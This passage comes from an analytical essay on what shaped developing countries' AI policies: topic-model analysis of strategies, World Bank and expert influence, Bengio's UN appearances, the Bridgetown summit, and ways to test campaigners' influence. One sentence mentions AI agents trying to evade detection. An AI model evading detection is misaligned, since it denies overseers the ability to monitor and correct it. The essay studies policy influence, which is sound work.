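Suppose "risk" makes up 4 per cent of the words in a safety topic and 0.5 per cent of those in a growth topic. In a strategy that is a quarter safety and three-quarters growth, it should make up 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 1.4 per cent of the words. The software works backwards from the word counts to find the topics and mixtures that best account for them. Researchers can then see which countries' policies resemble one another.

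LDA is a poor tool for finding out who influenced whom. It ignores word order, so a minister's warning that AI threatens human control may look nearly identical to another's claim that the threat is exaggerated. Researchers also choose the number of topics, and a different number can group the countries differently. Two governments' strategies may also be similar because one copied the other, both hired the same consultant, or both want jobs. The causal argument therefore depends on the process tracing, and the conference abstract doesn't specify which countries or documents the tracing covers.

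A published study using the same type of model gives the claim partial support. Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, describe influence as running upwards and sideways as well as from the top down. Multilateral organisations' documents mostly don't resemble national strategies, according to a summary from George Mason University. That is partly because a body such as the World Health Organization writes only about health. The World Bank's approach, however, has much in common with that of many developing countries. The Bank lends to those governments and advises them, so it could well have quietly promoted that approach, although it may also have learned from its borrowers. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* adds that developing countries learn from one another. For example, many have copied India's digital identity and payments system.

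Rwanda and Ghana count somewhat against the strongest version of the claim, because a German agency and an international non-profit helped with their strategies. But helping with a strategy is different from pushing a government to adopt one, and neither body is an intergovernmental organisation like the UN.

*The Missing Norm Champions* is also about AI policies in general, most of which are plans for growth, which governments already want. A rule that restrains AI developers offers a government less, so it may need champions even if national strategies did not.

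### Status and investment

Governments may also talk about AI to impress other governments or to attract money. Argentina's offer at the UN, which included tax incentives and a promise not to regulate early, was aimed at investors. India's summit continued a shift away from safety and towards innovation and showcasing national AI companies, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*. Safety groups increasingly met at events outside the main programme, but they should have been moving into it if advocacy had been driving the official agenda.

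Foreign rules can also influence governments that campaigners never contact. Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that regulation spilling over from larger markets pushes developing countries to adapt their institutions, while their dependence on a few countries and firms for capital and models limits their choices. A Kenyan software company that sells to Europe, for example, has a commercial reason to want Kenyan rules that European buyers recognise.

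These motives explain national strategies and summit invitations fairly well. They do less to explain why Kenya and South Africa supported mandatory testing, which promises no investment and might annoy American companies. Signing does bring some status by associating a country with respected signatories. Mottley's demand for an emergency cut-off is harder to explain this way, because although it may have raised her standing, it would make Barbados a more difficult customer.

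### The same experts in several places

Expert influence is more plausible than street pressure, because the experts met the officials. Yoshua Bengio spoke to the Security Council in September 2025 and again a year later. In February 2026 he opened a panel in Delhi that included Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). He co-chairs the UN panel with Ressa, and in July both joined Guterres remotely to present its findings, according to a UN transcript. The UN panel planned to hold its second meeting in person in Barbados in November, the month of the Bridgetown summit. Mottley therefore had easier access to leading AI scientists than most heads of government.

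Bengio and Ressa have both campaigned for red lines, which makes their influence hard to classify. If a minister hears from Bengio that AI agents try to evade detection and then supports incident reporting, a researcher could attribute that to advocacy or to learning. Knowing which role Bengio was speaking in helps somewhat. As co-chair of the panel he declines to recommend policies, but at the Council in 2026 he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Altman asked for much the same thing at the same meeting, though, so if a later text included it, readers could not tell from the text which of them its drafters had listened to.

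Governments also choose their experts. In 2025 Singapore invited researchers, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and published the result as the Singapore Consensus. This is probably the best-documented case of safety scientists shaping a text that a G77 government put its name to. Singapore was already interested enough to invite the scientists, so they probably influenced the contents of the text more than the government's concern about AI safety.

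Jody Williams, who coordinated the landmine campaign, and Melissa Parke, who directs the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, were due to speak at a report launch in Geneva on the day the UN dialogue opened. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* summarises the report's argument that India, Brazil, South Africa and others are already adopting compatible safeguards against extreme risks. If so, campaigners may be describing a change that would have happened without them. But the report also proposes a global compact, so its backers have a reason to present governments as already partway towards one.

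It also argues that countries without frontier developers can use their power as buyers and hosts ("demand-side governance") to influence how companies deploy AI. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Mottley wanted a cut-off to be a condition of sale. She may have read the report, heard the idea from someone who had, or thought of it herself, since any government that signs contracts could come up with it.

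### Evidence that would settle the question

Counts for 2017, 2022 and 2026 can't show when official concern rose. Transcripts of the Assembly's general debates are public, so a researcher could read every speech from 2017 to 2026 and record which dangers each government mentioned and in what words. A jump in 2023 would suggest that ChatGPT and the first summit raised concern. A jump in 2026 in the number of governments mentioning loss of control for the first time would suggest that the break-ins did.

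Dated drafts would be even more valuable. Løvold's hour-by-hour account of the Geneva weapons talks shows how much researchers can learn from successive drafts about who wanted what. With drafts of the Finnish and Norwegian call, researchers could find out whether Kenya or South Africa asked for the sentence about fair access. They could then ask the officials responsible whom those officials had spoken to, preferably without naming any campaign first, and ask the same questions of governments that declined to sign.

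Some of the records may be obtainable, since Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have freedom of information laws. A reasonable start would be to request a ministry's meeting records and correspondence on AI. Media Rights Agenda helped win Nigeria's law and knows how to use it.

Campaigners could also test their own influence. A group planning to brief 40 ministries could brief 20 chosen at random immediately and the rest six months later, then compare what the two sets of governments did in between. With so few governments, only a large effect would be detectable. If six of the briefed governments and two of the others signed a declaration, the difference could easily be due to chance. Officials also talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the ministries still waiting.
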